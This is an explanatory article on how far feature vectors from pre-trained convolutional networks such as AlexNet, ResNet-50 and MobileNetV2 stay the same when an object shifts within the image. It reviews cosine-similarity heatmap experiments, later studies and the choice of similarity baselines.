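# Shift invariance of features from pre-trained convolutional networks

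## Feature vectors, shifts and what invariance means

A convolutional neural network is a program, used mostly on images, that passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic with stored numbers called weights, which are learned from labelled examples. Many of the best-known networks were trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories. Each layer outputs its own list of numbers, called activations. The activations of a late layer describe images well, even images unrelated to those 1,000 categories. A list of activations used to describe an image is called a feature vector. An already trained network that people use without further training is called pre-trained or off-the-shelf.

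Shift invariance means that the feature vector stays the same when an object moves within the image, for example when a dog appears on the right side of a photograph instead of the left. Measurements show that common pre-trained networks are only partly shift invariant, although early researchers expected convolutional networks to have this property by design. Researchers still disagree about why the invariance is only partial.

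### From image to feature vector

A grey image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image is three such grids. A convolutional layer lays a small grid of weights, the filter, over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it and adds up the products. Then the filter moves along by one pixel and the layer computes the next sum. The output at position (i, j) is

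h(i, j) = u + Σ K(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

where x is the image, K the filter, u a constant, and the sum runs over the few offsets a and b that the filter covers. The weights K(a, b) do not depend on i or j, so one set of weights serves the whole image (weight sharing). The outputs form a new grid, a feature map, with large values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter. A layer has many filters and produces one map for each. Most networks then replace the negative values in the maps with zero, a step that goes by the name of rectification.

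Weight sharing greatly reduces the number of weights a layer has to store. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. A layer with a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions needs 10¹² weights. Sharing reduces this to about four million, and small filters reduce it further to a few hundred. The section also proves that a linear layer must share weights for its output to shift with its input. When the input is an image with a single bright pixel, the output is a map of the weights that lead out of that pixel. If moving the pixel only moves this map, the weights must be the same at every position. The proof assumes an infinite grid, whereas real images have edges.

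Without padding, a filter must fit entirely inside its input, so the output is usually smaller. A 3 × 3 filter fits into a 4 × 4 grid in only four places, which gives a 2 × 2 output, one of the cases that *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) illustrates. Ten layers of 5 × 5 filters would trim an image 240 pixels wide to 200. Padding prevents this loss by adding a frame of extra values, usually zeros, around the grid. Designers often want smaller maps deeper in the network because they take less computation. To get them, they use a stride of two or more, which moves the filter that many positions at a time, so the layer keeps only every second output or fewer. For an input of width n, a filter of width k, padding p on each side and stride s, the output width is (n + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1. A 3-wide filter with padding 1 therefore keeps a width of 224 at stride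 1 and halves it to 112 at stride 2.

Pooling layers also slide a window over each map, but they have no weights. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the window and average pooling keeps the mean, so a window with the values 0, 1, 3 and 4 gives 4 or 2. The usual window is 2 × 2 with stride 2, which divides the map into separate blocks. An example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* has a single active value moving along a row of a 4 × 4 map. Moving it from the first column to the second leaves the pooled output unchanged, since both columns belong to the same block. Moving it to the third column puts it in the next block, so the pooled value shifts by one cell. With this kind of pooling, half of all one-pixel moves leave the output unchanged.

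Different generations of convolutional networks process the last feature maps differently. AlexNet (2012) and the slightly later VGG family unroll the maps into one long list and feed it to fully connected layers. Every output of such a layer depends on every input, with a separate weight for each position. AlexNet has three of these layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8, and people commonly take feature vectors from them. Even in VGG-11, a small member of its family, the first fully connected layer is a matrix of 25,088 by 4,096, or about 103 million weights, according to a 2021 edition of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

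In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) proposed replacing fully connected layers with global average pooling, which averages each map over all positions and leaves one number per map. They mainly wanted to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network with too many weights to memorise its training pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, averaging gave an error of 10.41%, against 11.59% with a fully connected layer in its place. They also remarked that averaging "sums out the spatial information" and so makes the network more robust to shifts, but their comparison measured accuracy without shifting any objects. Later networks such as ResNet-50 also use global average pooling, followed by a single fully connected layer.

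### Why people reuse the features

Training a network from scratch takes a great deal of labelled data and computing time, and many people with an image problem have neither. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) instead used OverFeat, a network already trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They ran other images through it and took the 4,096 activations of its first fully connected layer as a feature vector for each image. They trained only a linear classifier, which separates classes with a flat boundary. On Pascal VOC 2007, a test with 20 kinds of object, this method scored a mean average precision of 73.9, against 71.1 for the best of three earlier systems. On indoor scenes it reached 58.4%, behind a specialised system at 64.0%. It overtook that system, with 69.0%, only after the team added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and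 rescaled the activations.

One test of pre-trained features has just under 6,000 training pictures for 200 species of bird, or about 30 per species. Thirty pictures can't show a species in every part of the frame, so it helps a great deal if the feature vector doesn't depend on where the bird sits. Position matters more directly in image retrieval, where a program returns the stored pictures whose vectors are closest to the vector of a query picture. The results should be the same if the photographer had stood one step to the left. Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, also mention the search for novel images, in which a program looks for pictures unlike any it has processed before. If position changes the vector, the program can mistake a familiar object in an unfamiliar place for something new.

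These networks are still used despite newer designs. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) point out that they supply the features for LPIPS, a common measure of how similar two images look to people, and that LPIPS is therefore also sensitive to shifts.

### Equivariance and invariance

Two properties are easy to confuse here. Let T be the operation that moves everything in an image by some fixed number of pixels, and let f be a layer or a whole network. Then, for every shift T and every image x,

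f(T x) = T f(x) means that f is shift equivariant, and

f(T x) = f(x) means that f is shift invariant.

When the input shifts, the output of an equivariant layer shifts by the same amount, while the output of an invariant layer does not change. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) defines invariance as producing exactly the same output, and Lee and colleagues adopted this definition.

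A signal of eight numbers can show the difference. The background is 0 and the object is the pair 1, 3. The filter has two weights, −1 and 1, so it subtracts each number from the one to its right, and its output is positive where the signal rises. Rectification then sets negative outputs to zero.

| Position of the object | Signal | Feature map | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third and fourth place | 0 0 1 3 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 | 3 |
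| Two places further right | 0 0 0 0 1 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 | 3 |

The feature map has moved two places along with the object, so the filter is equivariant. The sum is 3 both times, so filter and sum together are invariant. Global average pooling would divide the sum by seven, which preserves the invariance. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, state that if the response of a feature detector moves exactly with the image, its sum over all positions is invariant. This is because the shifted map contains the same numbers in different places, and a sum does not depend on their order. The rule applies to any pattern, including one that never occurred in training.

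Shift invariance discards information about position, which some tasks need. One exercise in the textbook is to build a network that can tell which of nine cells a digit is in, and a network that averages each map over all positions cannot do this. A program that draws a box around an object needs equivariance for the same reason. Invariance is the better property for describing what a picture contains.

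Shifting a real photograph is more complicated than the formula suggests, because pixels are lost on one side and a gap opens on the other. In experiments on small images, Zhang moved the lost pixels to the opposite edge, and for ImageNet he cropped a larger picture at slightly different positions. Lee and colleagues moved a cut-out object across a white background, so that only its position changed.

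### Near and far shifts, and a measure for both

Lee and colleagues distinguish local shift invariance, which is how little the feature vector changes when the object moves by a few pixels, from global shift invariance, which they define as the range of positions in the frame over which the features stay similar, given some threshold of similarity. They note that most earlier work had looked only at the local scale. A vector can have one kind of invariance without the other. If it changes by a tiny amount with every pixel, it is almost constant locally but may end up far from its starting value once the object has crossed the frame. Another vector may jump about from one pixel to the next without ever moving far from its starting value. Because the global definition includes a threshold, global invariance is a matter of degree, unlike invariance under Zhang's strict definition.

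To say how similar two feature vectors are, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so a vector and its double have similarity 1. Strict invariance therefore implies a similarity of 1, but the reverse is not true, because a shift could change only the vector's length.

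Lee and colleagues report average cosine similarities of about 0.95 for one layer of AlexNet and 0.83 for another, which correspond to angles of about 18 and 34 degrees. These angles are larger than the small gap below 1 might suggest. Razavian and colleagues gave their classifiers vectors scaled to length 1. The straight-line distance between two such vectors at an angle θ is √(2 − 2 cos θ), or about 0.32 and 0.58 here.

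The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of similarity measure. Without the final sum, the feature map in the table has a similarity of only 0.4 to its copy shifted by one place, and 0 to its copy shifted by two places, although the filter is perfectly equivariant.

### The old expectation and four explanations for its failure

Researchers hoped that convolution and pooling would make recognition independent of position before the term "convolutional network" was in use. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, described a network with shared weights and an early form of pooling, in which a cell responds whenever at least one of a group of neighbouring detectors does. The receptive field of each cell in the last layer covers the whole input. He trained the network on the digits 0 to 4 on a 16 × 16 grid and reported that the final response "is not affected by the pattern's position at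 all".

Modern networks are not shift-invariant. Azulay and Weiss found that a shift of one pixel can change a network's prediction for up to 30% of images. Researchers have offered four explanations, and the eight-number signal can illustrate three of them.

- **Subsampling.** Strides discard positions. Keep only every second value of the feature map, starting with the first, and the sum is 2 for the object in its original place but 1 after a move of one place. Zhang and Azulay and Weiss trace the trouble to aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely.
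- **Image borders.** Filters behave differently at the edge. Push the object to the far left, so that the signal begins 1, 3, and the rise from 0 to 1 falls outside the frame, which leaves a sum of 2. Padding with zeros repairs this toy case because its background is also zero, but on other backgrounds the padding itself can mark where the edge is.
- **Training data.** Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn to ignore shifts only for images close to those in the training set, and ImageNet photographs mostly have their object near the centre.
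- **The final layers.** Alabau-Bosque and colleagues blame the fully connected layers, which attach a separate weight to each position. With the weights 1 to 7 on the seven places of the map, the output is 8 for the first position in the table and 14 for the second. ResNet-50 averages over positions before its only fully connected layer and so has no such weights, yet its feature vectors change with position too.

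## The cosine-similarity test and its results by model and layer

Lee and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of how feature vectors change with position. They placed an object at every possible position in the frame, one pixel apart, and compared the vectors a network produced for the resulting images. A single experiment could therefore cover both shifts of a few pixels and shifts across the whole frame.

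### Objects, frames and image counts

Lee and colleagues took the objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have traced the outlines of objects. They cut out 20 objects from each of ten classes: car, airplane, boat, dog, bird, zebra, orange, banana, clock and laptop. They picked these classes for their variety and because ImageNet also contains them, so every network in the test had learned to recognise such objects. They resized each of the 200 cut-outs to 75 × 75 and 125 × 125 pixels, and pasted each version on a white image of 224 × 224 pixels.

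A patch of width w fits into a frame of width W at W − w + 1 positions in each direction. The small patch therefore has 224 − 75 + 1 = 150 positions across and 150 down, or 22,500 in total, and the large patch has 100 × 100 = 10,000. Every network processed all the images for 200 objects, 4.5 million with the small patch and 2 million with the large one. The small patch covers about 11% of the frame and can shift up to 149 pixels horizontally or vertically, while the large patch covers about 31% and can shift up to 99.

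Another way to shift an object is to cut a window out of a larger photograph and move the window. *Shift Invariance Experiments*, the companion website by Lee, Yang and Wang, shows both methods: a strawberry 100 pixels wide slides over a white frame, and a 224-pixel window moves over a 356-pixel photograph of a military jet. The window can move up to 132 pixels each way, so crops from opposite corners share only a 92 × 92 pixel block, about 17% of each image. If their feature vectors differ, the cause could be the jet's new position or the new content in the other 83%. A sliding patch avoids this problem because every image contains the same pixels in a different arrangement.

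The drawback is that few photographs look like a cut-out on plain white. Lee and colleagues call for tests with more patch sizes and with other background colours and textures. Their objects also stay entirely inside the frame, whereas real photographs often cut objects off at the edge.

### The procedure

To repeat the test, a reader would take these steps.

1. Cut an object out of its photograph and resize it to 75 × 75 or 125 × 125 pixels.
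2. Paste it into the top-left corner of a white 224 × 224 image and save the result. Move the patch by one pixel and save again, until it has been at every position.
3. Run each image through a pre-trained network and record the activations of one fully connected layer, before any rectification or conversion to probabilities.
4. Choose an anchor, the position whose feature vector serves as the reference. Lee and colleagues used five: top left, top right, centre, bottom left and bottom right.
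5. Compute the cosine similarity between the anchor's vector and the vector for every position.
6. Plot the values as a similarity heatmap, with one point per position and brighter colours for higher similarity. Average the heatmaps of all 200 objects.
7. For a single number, average the similarities over all positions for each object, and then take the mean and the standard deviation of the 200 results.

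A perfectly shift-invariant network would score 1 everywhere, for every anchor. The wording of step 3 matters when comparing results, because rectification changes the angles between vectors. The website has heatmaps of some AlexNet and VGG-16 layers before and after rectification.

Lee and colleagues tested three networks from the PyTorch software library, with designs dating from 2012 to 2018: AlexNet; ResNet-50, a far deeper network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers; and MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. They tested each with and without Zhang's anti-aliasing, which blurs the feature maps before subsampling. Training used random crops covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and mirrored half of the pictures, so the networks had processed objects in many positions before the test.

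The team tested all three fully connected layers of AlexNet. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 have only one such layer, which outputs a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, as fc8 does in AlexNet. The experiment did not include the averaged feature maps just before that layer, which many people take as features when they reuse ResNet-50.

### Similarity by network and layer

The table gives the average similarities that Lee and colleagues measured for the untreated networks with the centre and top-left anchors.

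| Network and layer | Large patch, centre | Large patch, top left | Small patch, centre | Small patch, top left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | 0.928 | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.754 |
| AlexNet fc7 | 0.977 | 0.949 | 0.967 | 0.931 |
| AlexNet fc8 | 0.955 | 0.918 | 0.937 | 0.889 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.961 | 0.945 | 0.949 | 0.921 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.954 | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.897 |

No layer is strictly invariant. The lowest value, 0.754 for fc6, corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees between the anchor's vector and a typical other vector of the same object.

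In AlexNet, similarity is lowest in fc6, which takes the feature maps as input, highest in fc7, and in between in fc8. Based on this table, fc7 is therefore the best choice for AlexNet features that depend little on position. Comparing layers requires some care, though, because pictures of different objects can also have similar vectors, more so in some layers than in others. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) therefore rescales the cosine by the similarity between different objects.

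The averages also hide differences between objects. With the large patch and the top-left anchor, the standard deviation across the 200 objects is 0.016 for fc7 and 0.032 for fc8. The gap between fc7 and ResNet-50 in the same column is only 0.004, so their order can easily reverse for an individual object.

Small patches score lower than large ones in every row. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the greater distance a small patch can travel, which is consistent with the measurements. The average shift is about 1.5 times as long for the small patch, and its score, measured from the top-left anchor, falls short of 1 by 1.35 to 1.5 times as much. But the experiment changed both patch size and path length, so part of the effect could come from size alone. Comparing the small patch only over the 100 × 100 positions that correspond to the large patch's path would have separated the two effects.

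The centre anchor scores higher than any corner anchor in every row. This is expected if similarity falls with distance, because the centre is on average half as far from the other positions as a corner is. The average distance is about 38 pixels from the centre and 76 from a corner for the large patch, and 57 and 114 for the small one. The ratio is exactly half because dividing the square of positions into four quarters gives four half-size copies of the whole, each with the central position at one corner. The maximum distances differ by the same factor. With the large patch, a corner can be up to 99 pixels from another position in each direction, while the centre is never more than about 50 away.

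A high centre score therefore does not show that a network describes central objects more consistently. Testing this would require comparing anchors over equal distances, which the published averages do not allow. The four corners do have equal distances, and their averages differ slightly. The top left has the highest average of the four in every row, and the bottom right has the lowest or ties for lowest. ResNet-50 has the widest gap with the small patch, 0.921 against 0.892. Lee and colleagues do not explain this difference.

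### What the heatmaps show

The heatmaps show details that the averages don't. Lee, Yang and Wang put 100 of them on the paper's website, covering five anchors, two patch sizes and ten combinations of network and layer, half of them anti-aliased.

One pattern is a gradual change in similarity across the frame. With the centre anchor, similarity stays fairly even over the middle of the picture and drops towards the corners. With the top-left anchor, it declines as the object moves away from that corner. This pattern appears in all the networks and is stronger for the small patch, which can move further.

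Similarity also rises and falls regularly over a few pixels, which creates a grid pattern on top of the drift. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in all layers of the networks without anti-aliasing, most clearly in AlexNet's fc8, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. Each point in a heatmap averages 200 objects, so the pattern must recur at the same positions for most of them, which fits the suspicion that subsampling causes it. The anti-aliased versions show the pattern weakly or not at all.

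The averages in the table may also reflect the grid. If the shortfall from 1 grew in proportion to distance, it would be twice as large for the top-left anchor as for the centre anchor. For the large patch, it is 2.4 times as large in fc6 and 2.2 times in fc7, but only 1.8 times in fc8, 1.5 times in MobileNetV2 and 1.4 times in ResNet-50. In the last three, which also have the clearest grid, a larger share of the loss in similarity occurs after a short move. A drift that is steep at first and then levels off would produce the same ratios, so they do not prove that the grid is responsible.

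### Horizontal and vertical shifts

The heatmaps also show that the vectors change less when an object moves sideways than when it moves up or down. Lee and colleagues saw this most clearly in fc7 with the top-left anchor. In fc6 with the centre anchor, the bright area is a horizontal oval.

All three networks use square filters and equal strides in both directions, so the layer design doesn't obviously explain the difference. Lee and colleagues suspected that it came from training on mirrored images. Mirroring changes an object's horizontal position but not its vertical position, so the training images might vary more horizontally, which could make the networks less sensitive to horizontal shifts.

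To test whether random mirroring caused the bias, they trained one AlexNet on ImageNet with mirroring and one without, then made heatmaps of the fc8 features with the large patch. They saw no significant difference between the two networks, so they rejected this explanation and concluded that the bias "must be a result of the dataset or architecture".

The test is evidence against mirroring as the explanation, but it is not conclusive. Each network trained for 5 epochs (passes through the training pictures), while the original AlexNet trained for 90. Lee and colleagues considered 5 sufficient for a comparison, but a slight effect of mirroring might take longer to appear. They compared the heatmaps by eye and reported no similarity values for the two networks. They also showed only fc8, although the horizontal preference had been clearest in fc7 and fc6. Repeating the test with full training,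 several runs and a similarity value for each direction would be much more informative.

*ForAug* (2025), a study of a training method that pastes objects onto new backgrounds, reports another case in which mirroring failed to even out the effect of position. Networks trained on ImageNet recognised objects slightly better on the right side of the image than on the left, even though mirroring half of the training pictures should have made the two sides equivalent.

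If mirroring is not the cause, the photographs are a likelier source than the square filters. Most photographs are wider than they are tall, so a random crop has more room to move sideways, which could teach a network more about horizontal shifts. The test objects could also be the cause, because cars, boats and laptops have long horizontal edges, and sliding such an edge along its own direction changes few pixels. Lee and colleagues did not turn the patches by 90 degrees, which would have shown whether the preference comes from the objects or the networks.

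DINOv2 shows a related asymmetry. It is a transformer, which cuts an image into tiles and learns which tiles to combine, and it has no convolutional layers after the first step. *Chirality in Action* (2025) tracked how much DINOv2's feature vectors vary while an object moves through a series of frames, and found different sensitivity to horizontal and vertical motion. It also found that DINOv2 encodes vertical position better than horizontal position. These findings make convolution a less likely cause of the asymmetry. However, the position classifiers that Lee and colleagues trained on their vectors could tell left from right more reliably than top from bottom, so the two results do not fully match.

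### Is ResNet-50 more fragile than AlexNet?

Lee and colleagues' similarity tables mostly contradict the claims in their introduction that more accurate networks are more sensitive to shifts and that ResNet-50 is worse in this respect than the simpler AlexNet. Five anchors and two patch sizes allow ten comparisons with each layer of AlexNet. ResNet-50 has the higher similarity in all ten comparisons with fc6 and all ten with fc8. Its similarity is lower than that of fc7 in all ten comparisons, by 0.003 to 0.031.

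The fairest comparison is with AlexNet's fc8, since both layers produce scores for the same 1,000 categories. ResNet-50's similarity is higher by 0.006 to 0.048. MobileNetV2, whose accuracy is between those of AlexNet and ResNet-50, also has a similarity between theirs for all four corner anchors, but for the centre anchor it is 0.001 or 0.002 below fc8. For category scores, similarity from the corner anchors therefore rises with accuracy. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, but these results don't support the claim that more accurate networks are more fragile.

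The claim makes more sense if it refers to the grid, which is clearer in ResNet-50 than in fc6 or fc7. However, fc8 is also on the list of layers with the most distinct grid.

A much larger survey also contradicts the general claim. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of pre-trained models, including convolutional networks and transformers. It used a derivative to measure how fast a model's output departs from equivariance under an infinitely small shift of the input. For a classifier, this is the same as a departure from invariance, because category scores have no position that could move with the object. Larger and more accurate models tended to have smaller errors, whatever their architecture. Because the method measures only the start of a shift, the survey does not show what happens when an object crosses the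 frame.

### Averages and thresholds

Lee and colleagues' definition of global invariance requires a similarity threshold, but they never choose one. Their tables instead give averages over all positions.

The two measures can rank networks differently. Suppose network A has a similarity of 0.95 at every position, while network B has 1.00 over half of the positions and 0.90 over the other half. Both average 0.95. With a threshold of 0.93, A is invariant over the whole frame and B over half of it. With a threshold of 0.97, A is invariant only at the anchor, while B is still invariant over half of the frame. An image search that treats all vectors above a fixed similarity as matches would behave very differently with these two networks.

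Counting the points above the threshold in the heatmaps is enough to apply the definition. Visitors to the companion website can do this roughly by eye, using a slider that sets the lowest value on the colour scale. A published table of the share of positions above 0.90 or 0.95 would have been more useful than the averages, although any such cut-off also needs a justification.

### Tests on newer networks

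Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment, with frozen feature vectors and an object at every position in the frame, on a convolutional network released after 2018. Several later studies come close, but they either use feature vectors with only short shifts or cover the whole frame and measure classification accuracy instead.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested feature vectors from ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks from 2022. They resized photographs to 256 × 256 pixels, cropped a 224-pixel window and moved it by up to nine pixels. They used each vector to find the most similar picture among 1,300 photographs of the same category, and checked whether the shifted image led to the same picture. They did not report cosine similarities. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the retrieved picture stayed the same, for 1,000 test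 images.

| Network | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76 | 70 | 67 | 63 |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 83 | 78 | 74 | 71 |
| ConvNeXt-L (large) | 86 | 82 | 80 | 77 |

The newer networks are more stable, and the larger and more accurate ConvNeXt-L is the most stable of the three, in line with the survey by Gruver and colleagues. But a one-pixel shift still changes the retrieved picture in about one case in seven for ConvNeXt-L. The category that the networks assign changes much less often. For ResNet-50, it stays the same after a one-pixel shift in 94.5% of cases, so classification results can hide changes that matter in image search. The retrieval test does not measure how large those changes are, because a tiny change in the vector can swap two stored pictures that are almost equally close to the query. Moving the window also brings in new pixels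 at the edge, which a sliding patch avoids.

To test positions across the whole frame, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *SI-Score*, pasted objects covering 20% of the image at 441 positions on natural backgrounds. They plotted accuracy at each position as a percentage of the best accuracy at any position. They compared two versions of ResNet-50 that normalise (rescale) activations inside the network differently. The version with batch normalisation, the original method, was less robust to changes in position than the one with group normalisation, so results for one ResNet-50 need not hold for another.

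*ForAug* placed objects in the nine cells of a 3 × 3 grid and measured how far average accuracy in the eight outer cells fell below accuracy in the centre. Relative to the centre, the drop was 24.0% for ResNet-50, 21.2% for the deeper ResNet-101, and between 17.7% and 23.3% for eight transformers. The convolutional networks were therefore not clearly worse than transformers of the same period.

The effect of position also depends on object size. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, erased the original object from a photograph and pasted an object in the centre or the top-right corner. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 38.6% in the centre to 32.5% in the corner for objects 56 pixels wide, but only from 65.9% to 64.2% for objects 112 pixels wide. Shifts also had a worse effect on small patches than on large ones in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but the small patches moved further.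 ConvNeXt-Base did best at every size and position among the networks Fatima and colleagues tested, which they credit to the heavy variation in its training pictures.

In the most recent work on a convolutional network, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues shifted ImageNet pictures by up to 50 pixels in each direction and measured the loss of accuracy in VGG-16, a network from 2014. They filled the gaps with repeated copies of the picture to avoid a black border. The standard network had an average relative loss of 0.09. They also found periodic patterns of sensitivity, which resemble the grid in the heatmaps of feature vectors.

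Other recent tests of position mostly concern transformers. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 models, nearly all transformers, from the family of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Every model named the objects in a picture less reliably when the main object was away from the centre. For one of the larger versions of the original CLIP, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 76.7%. In several models, Chew and colleagues traced the loss to the last step, which combines the information from all the tiles into one vector. The vectors of the individual tiles still contained information about the object.

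## What a high cosine similarity does and does not show

For several layers, Lee and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between shifted copies of an object. A value this high would be weak evidence of shift invariance if pictures of two different objects also had a similarity of 0.90. Researchers who measure shift invariance have been inconsistent about correcting for the similarity between different objects.

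### From Euclidean distance to cosine

An early measure, from *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018), included such a correction. Kauderer-Abrams trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then placed a digit in the centre of a black 40 × 40 frame and moved it by up to ten pixels in each direction, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions. For each position, Kauderer-Abrams computed the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the network's outputs for the centred and shifted digit, and divided it by the median distance between outputs for digits of different classes. The result is 0 if the shift did not change the output, and 1 if the two outputs are as far apart as those for a typical pair of digits from different classes.

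A plot of the 441 values is called a translation-sensitivity map (translation means shift). It works like a similarity heatmap with the anchor in the centre. To compare several networks in one chart, Kauderer-Abrams averaged each map over all shifts of the same length. The average hides differences between directions, and Kauderer-Abrams calls it a rough measure because most of the maps varied with direction.

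In *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021) kept the maps but replaced Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, arguing that unnormalised distances cannot be compared between layers whose activations differ in size. Kauderer-Abrams had already removed these differences of scale by dividing by the median. Cosine similarity also removes them, but it drops the comparison with other objects that the median provided.

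To check that cosine similarity was a sensible replacement, Myburgh and colleagues mapped cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and classification accuracy for each MNIST digit. Similarity and distance correlated very strongly with accuracy and with each other. These correlations are weaker support for cosine similarity than they seem, because all three measures tend to get worse as a digit moves away from the centre, and almost any measure that does so would correlate with accuracy. The network also classified more than 99% of unshifted digits correctly, so the check could not show how cosine similarity behaves in a network that cannot recognise anything.

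The check also could not show whether cosine or distance is the better measure when a shift changes a vector's length, which affects the distance but not the cosine. Cosine is more sensible for category scores, because doubling all the scores leaves the same category on top. The change in length can matter for a classifier that takes in feature vectors without rescaling them.

Myburgh and colleagues also warn against comparing vectors of different sizes, because the average Euclidean distance tends to rise and the average cosine similarity tends to fall as the number of entries grows. For example, if the entries of two random vectors are equally likely to be positive or negative, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√n away from zero, where n is the number of entries. That is 0.32 for 10 entries and 0.016 for 4,096. They therefore used padding to give all the final maps the same 5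 × 5 size when they compared the convolutional layers of different networks.

This warning affects some comparisons in Lee and colleagues' tables. Vectors from AlexNet's fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 entries, while those from fc8, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 have 1,000. The difference in size makes it unfair to compare fc7 with fc8 or ResNet-50, but it doesn't affect comparisons between fc6 and fc7 or between fc8 and ResNet-50. If size has the effect that Myburgh and colleagues describe, it lowers fc7's similarity, so fc7's lead over the smaller layers would be even larger without it.

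### The collapse problem and the invariance metric

Biscione and Bowers (2020), in *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs*, also used plain cosine similarity at first, comparing the vector of an object at the left edge of the frame with the vectors of the same object further to the right. A year later, in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, they replaced the measure because they had found that some untrained networks collapse. A collapsed network, which they describe as "being invariant to anything", produces nearly the same vector for every picture and puts all of them in the same category. Shifted copies of an object then have a similarity close to 1, even though the network cannot tell objects apart.

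Their invariance metric compares two averages. Both use objects of 50 × 50 pixels on a black 224 × 224 frame, with a fixed base position at the left edge, halfway up. For every other position θ,

- T(θ) is the average cosine similarity between an object at the base position and the same object at θ, and
- U(θ) is the average cosine similarity between one object at the base position and a different, randomly chosen object at θ.

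The metric is

I(θ) = (T(θ) − U(θ)) / (1 − U(θ)).

Cosine similarity can be rescaled using the similarity between different objects as a baseline. The rescaled score is 1 if the shift leaves the feature vector's direction unchanged, 0 if a shifted copy is no more similar to the original than a different object is, and negative if the copy is even less similar.

Suppose T is 0.95. If different objects have a similarity of U = 0.90, then I = 0.05/0.10 = 0.50. If U is only 0.60, then I = 0.35/0.40 = 0.875. So at the same raw similarity, a shift can change the vector half as much as swapping the object would, or only an eighth as much.

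Rearranging the formula gives 1 − I = (1 − T)/(1 − U), which is the distance between shifted copies divided by the distance between different objects, where distance is one minus the cosine. Kauderer-Abrams's measure is also such a ratio. For vectors scaled to length 1, one minus the cosine is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the two measures differ mainly in whether they square the distances and how they average them. Biscione and Bowers therefore brought back, for cosine similarity, the correction that Myburgh and colleagues had dropped.

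A simplified model shows what the correction does. Assume that every feature vector is the sum of a part shared by all pictures and a part specific to the object, at right angles to each other. Assume also that all specific parts are equally long and that those of different objects are at right angles. If the shared part makes up 90% of the squared length, two different objects have a similarity of 0.90, and two shifted copies of one object have a similarity of T = 0.90 + 0.10ρ, where ρ is the cosine similarity of their specific parts. The invariance metric, (T − 0.90)/0.10, therefore equals ρ, the similarity that remains after removing the shared part. The angle between the specific parts is 60 degrees in the first case above and 29 degrees in the second, while the raw similarity of 0.95 corresponds to 18 degrees in both. Real feature vectors fit this model only roughly.

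### What the missing baseline means for the heatmaps

Lee and colleagues do not report the similarity between images of different objects. Such images probably have a lot in common, because the background is always white. Whatever the objects and wherever they are, at least 78% of pixels are white in both images with the small patch, and at least 38% with the large patch. A similarity of 0.95 between two such images is therefore hard to interpret by itself.

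The missing baseline could change the ranking of layers. For the large patch and the top-left anchor, the similarity is 0.949 in fc7 and 0.918 in fc8, so fc7 seems less sensitive to position. Taking one minus the cosine as the distance again, fc7 also scores higher than fc8 on the invariance metric only if different objects are at least 62% as far apart in fc7 as in fc8. If the baseline U were 0.90 in fc7 and 0.75 in fc8, fc7 would score 0.49 and fc8 0.67. The same uncertainty applies to comparisons between networks, including those between a network and its anti-aliased version, because each network has its own baseline.

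Comparisons within one layer of one network are safer. If the baseline is about the same at all positions, the invariance metric only rescales a heatmap, so the grid pattern, the drift across the frame and the preference for horizontal shifts remain. Biscione and Bowers compute the baseline U separately for each position, so they do not need this assumption.

Lee and colleagues could have calculated a baseline without making new images, since they had vectors for 200 objects at the same positions. Because they had 20 objects from each class, they could have calculated one baseline between classes and another within a class. The similarity between a zebra and a clock is a fair baseline for a program that sorts pictures into broad categories. For a program that has to tell 200 species of bird apart, the similarity between two birds is more relevant. That similarity is probably higher, which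 would make the same network look less invariant.

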